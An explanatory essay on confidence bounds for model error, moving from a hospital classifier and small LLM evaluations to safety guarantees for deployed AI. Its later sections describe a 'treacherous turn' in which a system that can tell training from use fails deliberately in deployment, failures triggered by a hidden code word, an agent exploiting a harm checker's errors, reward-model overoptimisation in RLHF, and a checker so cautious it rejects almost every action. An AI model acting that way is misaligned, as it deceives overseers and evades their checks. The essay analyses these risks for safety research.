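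A few target labels can be enough to distinguish an accurate classifier from one that guesses. Suppose a pathologist at a new hospital labels twenty tissue patches from different patients, half with tumour and half without. A classifier with 95% accuracy has a 99.7% chance of getting at least 16 right, compared with 0.6% for one that guesses.

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose the hospital labels 300 patients, drawn at random from those it will treat, and tests a model that was finished beforehand. The number of errors follows a binomial distribution with error probability equal to the target risk. Only one model is tested, so the proof needs no union bound over the hypothesis class. D, λ and β don't appear either, because the patients come from the target distribution.

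If the model makes no errors, the exact 95% upper limit is the error rate p at which a perfect score would have a probability of 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1.0\%.$$

Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser limit of 7.1%. The normal approximation has the opposite problem. Its 95% interval is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{300}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed error rate. With no errors, the interval has zero width, as if the hospital had proved that the model never fails. If the true error rate is 0.1%, this happens in 74% of samples, so an interval that should contain the truth 95% of the time contains it at most 26% of the time.

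The next table compares two-sided intervals. The exact limit for no errors is 1.2% here because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of failure at each end. The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but calculates the standard error from each candidate error rate instead of the observed one.

| Errors in 300 trials | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 1.2% |
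| 1 | −0.3% to 1.0% | 0.1% to 1.9% | 0.0% to 1.8% |
| 60 | 15.5% to 24.5% | 15.9% to 24.9% | 15.6% to 25.0% |

With 60 errors the choice hardly matters. It matters most for rare failures, which are often the ones a hospital worries about.

### Choosing among 1,000 models

The limit of 1.0% doesn't hold if the hospital used the same 300 patients to choose the model. Suppose it tests 1,000 candidates that each err on 2% of patients. A given candidate makes no errors with probability 0.23%, so on average 2.3 of the 1,000 will have a perfect score. The union bound allows each candidate a failure probability of 0.05/1,000, which gives

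$$p=1-\Big(\frac{0.05}{1000}\Big)^{1/300}\approx3.2\%.$$

A thousandfold choice therefore raises the limit only about threefold. The hospital must fix the candidates before the test.

Splitting the sample can give a tighter limit. If the hospital chooses a model on 150 patients and that model makes no errors on the other 150, the exact upper limit on its error rate is 2.0%, with no correction needed for the choice of model. The risk is that the chosen model may make errors on the second group, which would raise the limit.

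### The argument over small language-model tests

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the normal approximation from the central limit theorem (CLT) for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Such tests are common because expert questions are expensive. The paper's examples include a competition with 15 problems and a test of tool use with 20.

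Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing each model's true accuracy uniformly from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often on smaller tests. Intervals from the bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the data, also missed too often. The researchers recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, and consider the exact interval too wide in practice.

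They drew the true accuracies from a uniform distribution, which matches the Bayesian interval's prior and so favours that interval. They therefore repeated the simulations with other distributions, and the Bayesian interval generally still did at least as well as the normal interval. They accept that the normal approximation is usually adequate when its assumptions hold, but argue that it is hard to tell in advance when a sample is large enough and that the alternatives are just as easy to use.

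For a guarantee, though, the exact interval seems preferable, because its one-sided 95% limit never fails more than 5% of the time. The simulations average over many true accuracies, whereas a hospital wants a limit that holds for its own model. After no errors in 300 trials, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is 0.89%. A model with a true error rate of 0.9% has a 6.6% chance of producing that result, so the Wilson limit fails for that model more than 5% of the time.

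All these intervals assume independent trials. If the 300 X-rays come from 30 patients, ten each, and the model is always right or always wrong about a given patient, the hospital has only 30 independent trials. If the model makes no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is then 9.5%. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a less extreme case, with questions grouped by topic or passage, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), which cites their paper, applies the same concern to planning a test, since precision depends on the number of sources as well as the number of problems.

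### Held-out data and future patients

Testing on held-out data usually gives a narrower interval for a model's error than a learning bound does. Bottou says that, for independent draws from one distribution, the narrower interval easily makes up for the smaller training set. If the sample is too small to set any examples aside, Bottou recommends cross-validation. This involves training several models, each with a different part of the data left out, testing each on the part it didn't see, and averaging their predictions.

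The held-out patients must also represent the patients on whom the hospital will use the model. Bottou calls gathering representative data the hardest part of building a machine-learning application, and illustrates the difficulty with a sample drawn from one of two distributions, chosen at random before collection begins. In a hospital, the hidden choice might be a scanner setting. Suppose a model never errs under one setting and errs on 10% of patients under the other, and the hospital collects all 300 test patients under the first. Random splits of those patients will give consistent results, and the exact limit on the error rate will be 1.0%. Collecting 30,000 patients under the same setting would lower the limit to 0.01%, but the model would still err on 10% of patients after the setting changed.

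## Arguments about safety guarantees for deployed AI

A hospital can retest its classifier after changing a scanner setting, but when an AI agent runs software or controls equipment by itself, its first failure after a change may do serious harm. Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, have therefore looked for ways to guarantee safety in advance.

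### Guarantees without a fixed distribution

As the source and target distributions become more different, behaviour that was too rare to matter in training can become common. A theorem that bounded a model's errors without assuming identically distributed data would seem to remove much of this problem. The bound would have to hold at finite times, because an asymptotic result allows any number of errors before it takes effect. It would also have to cover a hypothesis class large enough to contain highly capable models.

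Theorems of this kind exist for online learning, in which a method predicts one label at a time and then sees the correct one. Suppose patients are ill only when a reading is above a certain threshold, and that threshold is one of a million possible values. A method that predicts by majority vote among the thresholds still consistent with the data eliminates at least half of them with each mistake. It therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, whatever readings arrive, in any order.

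Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, extends this idea to every pattern a computer can generate. It gives every program that predicts a sequence of zeros and ones a prior weight of $2^{-k}$, where k is the program's length in bits. It then predicts with the weighted average, updating the weights by Bayes' rule. If some program of 1,000 bits always predicts correctly, the average gives the true sequence a probability of at least $2^{-1000}$. Each wrong prediction at least halves the probability assigned to the sequence so far, so there can be at most 1,000 of them. No computer can carry out the method in full, and nobody knows the length of the correct program for the real world. But the bound holds at every finite time and assumes no fixed distribution.

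The objection is that this bound limits how many errors occur but not when. Suppose another program matches the correct one until some critical event and then gives a disastrous answer. If this program is ten bits shorter than the correct one, it has 1,024 times the weight, and data from before the event can't change that ratio because both programs predict it equally well. The method therefore follows the wrong program at the critical event and makes one error, which is well within the limit of 1,000.

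A learned system that could tell training from use might do this deliberately, since its wrong answers have consequences only in use. Alignment researchers call this a treacherous turn. It is unclear whether such a program would be shorter than the correct one, because adding an exception to a program normally makes it longer. But the example shows that a finite-time bound that doesn't assume a fixed distribution can still allow a disastrous error.

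### A failure rate of one in a million

Low average error is weak evidence about rare, severe failures even when the distribution is fixed. If a model errs on 1% of 10,000 test questions, the standard error of that error rate is about 0.1 percentage points. A severe failure once in 100,000 questions changes the average by 0.001 percentage points, far too little to detect.

Giving severe failures a larger loss doesn't solve the problem. If one severe failure counts as much as a million ordinary errors, a failure rate of one in 100,000 adds 10 to the expected loss. But losses now range from zero to a million, so Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 questions is about 12,000, which is far larger than the increase it would need to detect.

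Counting severe failures directly is better, but it takes many trials. To certify a rate of at most one in a million at 95% confidence, the exact limit for a test without failures requires

$$n\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-10^{-6})}\approx 3.0\text{ million}$$

independent trials. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. A system that passes and then handles 100 million requests a day could still fail 100 times a day.

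The certificate covers only the distribution of the trials. Under covariate shift, the failure rate can grow by a factor of up to β, the largest ratio of deployment density to trial density. If β is 10,000, a failure rate of one in a million in trials could become 1% in deployment. This would happen if the system failed on only one kind of request, which made up one in a million trials and 1% of requests in deployment. To guarantee a deployment rate of one in a million from these trials alone, the developer would have to show a trial rate of at most one in ten billion, which would take about 30 billion trials without a failure.

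Adversaries choose their requests to make a system fail, so β may have no useful upper limit. If a failure depends on a code word that never occurs in testing, the test distribution does not overlap with the requests that trigger the failure, and no number of trials is enough to detect it.

### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action just before an agent takes it, because testing every possible input is impossible. The checker keeps a set of theories about the world and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Each theory gives the proposed action a probability of causing harm. The checker needs to bound that probability under the correct theory without knowing which theory is correct.

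Suppose there are three theories, which had equal prior weights.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Probability that the action causes harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.50% |

The products add up to 0.77%, so a checker that averages over the theories and rejects actions with a risk above 1% would allow this one. If B or C is correct, the true risk is above 1%.

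Bengio and colleagues' first result assumes that observations are drawn independently from one distribution. The checker multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm under that theory, selects the theory with the largest product, and uses its harm probability as the upper bound. With enough data, the correct theory becomes the most probable, so any theory with a larger product must have a higher harm probability, and the bound is valid. The result is asymptotic because the bound is guaranteed only after some unknown number of observations N.

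The second result holds at every time and allows the data to change in any way the correct theory describes. The proof uses the reciprocal of the correct theory's probability given the data, which new data never increase on average. An extension of Markov's inequality to whole sequences then shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, the correct theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior weight.

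The checker ranks the theories by probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the correct theory's prior weight, the correct theory stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1−δ. As long as it is on the list, the highest harm probability that any listed theory assigns is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

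With prior weights of one third and 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0167. Setting it to 0.016 keeps A and B on the list but drops C, so the bound is 2%. If the correct theory's prior weight might be as low as one tenth, α must be below 0.005, which keeps C on the list and raises the bound to 50%. The guarantee therefore applies at finite times, but it requires a lower limit on the correct theory's prior weight, and nobody can check that limit.

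This approach partly answers the objection about Solomonoff induction. A wrong program with 1,024 times the weight dominates an average, but it can't remove the correct program from the list. If the correct program predicts harm, the checker rejects the action. However, α would have to be below $2^{-1000}$ to keep a correct program of 1,000 bits on the list, and a list that long would probably include some program that predicts harm from almost any action.

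Bengio and colleagues observed this overcaution in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee required α below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the checker rejected almost every action, which kept both explosions and rewards low. With intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a checker that averaged over the theories.

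Even if a bound holds for each action, the risk of harm accumulates over many actions. If every action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, a million independent actions have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. A practical checker would also have to approximate the probabilities with a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit that network's errors.

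### Learning from feedback with a shifted reward model

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training creates a distribution shift, because the language model's new answers differ from the earlier models' answers that the reward model learned from. Training can also push the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates.

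Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between a language model's measured score and its true score. Both scores subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is b times ℓ, the logarithm of how much likelier an answer has become. To limit the effect of extreme values, developers often clip ℓ to lie between −τ and τ. For a model fixed before a test with m prompts and k answers to each, the difference is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most

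$$\underbrace{(1+2b\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2mk}}\right)}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{C\sqrt{L}}_{\text{reward shift}}+\underbrace{b\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(|\ell|-\tau,0)\big]}_{\text{clipping}}.$$

L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. C is the square root of the average squared density ratio between the distribution of the language model's current prompts and answers and that training distribution.

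More test prompts shrink only the sampling term. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, L is 0.01, and one kind of answer makes up 0.1% of the reward model's training data but 10% of the current answers. C is then 3.3 and the reward-shift term is 0.33. With b = 0.1, τ = 5, four answers per prompt and 95% confidence, increasing the number of prompts from 10,000 to a million reduces the sampling term from 0.044 to 0.0044 but leaves the reward-shift term at 0.33.

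More preference labels can reduce L, and labels for the language model's current answers can also reduce C. The clipping term remains even with unlimited data unless the developer raises τ, but raising τ widens the sampling term. Tang and colleagues show that, at the best τ for their bound, the fraction of answers clipped shrinks as the test grows. In this example, that fraction is about 4.4% for 10,000 prompts.

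The bound can easily become vacuous for long answers. If training makes each of an answer's 500 tokens (words or parts of words) 10% more likely, the density ratio for that answer is $1.1^{500}$, or about $5\times10^{20}$. If this ratio is typical of the current answers, C is about 20 billion. The bound also applies only to the average score, so even a small value wouldn't rule out rare, severe failures.

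### Mistake bounds that are hard to compute

In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) apply online learning to a language model's responses. They treat each safe response as a rule for which tokens belong in it, and count each departure from that rule as a mistake. The Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses is the lowest limit on mistakes that any method can guarantee. This dimension is 19 for the million thresholds.

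Spelda and Stritecky argue that nobody can compute or closely approximate this dimension in a reasonable time, even from a table of all tokens and safe responses. Neither a responsible user nor an attacker can therefore predict how many mistakes the model will make. Spelda and Stritecky think this unpredictability may benefit safety because it also limits attackers.

The hardness result they use assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time even for methods that use random choices. That assumption is false, because Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that takes less than exponential time, and OpenAI also found one. But results that relied on the hypothesis may still be true, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out.

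Manurangsi (2022), in *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*, provides separate support by deriving a similar hardness result from the planted clique hypothesis, which holds that a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network is hard to find. The new algorithms also do not help in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory.

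The step from computational hardness to safety seems weaker. A hardness theorem concerns worst-case sets of responses, and a particular developer's set may be easier. Attackers also don't need to know the Littlestone dimension. In one of Spelda and Stritecky's tests, a false hint in the request led a language model to contradict the answer they had designated as safe.

### Caution when inputs look unfamiliar

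Another approach is to accept that a system will meet inputs for which its training data don't determine the right action. Suppose an agent learned to free disk space on computers where every old file was a spare copy. Its training fits both "delete old files" and "delete spare copies", so it should stop or ask on a computer whose old files are unique.

A system that can stop or ask for help needs a different guarantee from accuracy on every target. It must rarely proceed when it would fail badly, and stopping or asking must itself be safe. The first condition has to hold at finite times and on the unfamiliar inputs themselves, since failing to stop or ask even once may cause a disaster. Unnecessary requests for help mostly cause delays, so an average or asymptotic guarantee may be adequate for them. A developer can measure the rate of unnecessary requests on familiar inputs with an ordinary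 test, but can't measure how often the system wrongly proceeds on inputs that nobody has collected.

In 2025, Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell gave a method for an agent to avoid catastrophic errors by asking a mentor for help. They proved that, as time goes to infinity, the agent's performance approaches the mentor's and its rate of requests goes to zero. The limit alone doesn't determine the mentor's workload. If the number of requests grew like $t^{0.9}$, the agent would still ask about 250,000 times in its first million steps.

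It is also difficult for an agent to detect when to ask for help. Tu Trinh and colleagues studied a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand wall during training, so an agent could learn to run to the wall instead of the coin. When the coin moved, sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did worse than simply asking for help after a long time without success. An agent following that rule would ask too late to prevent an action that does immediate, irreversible harm.
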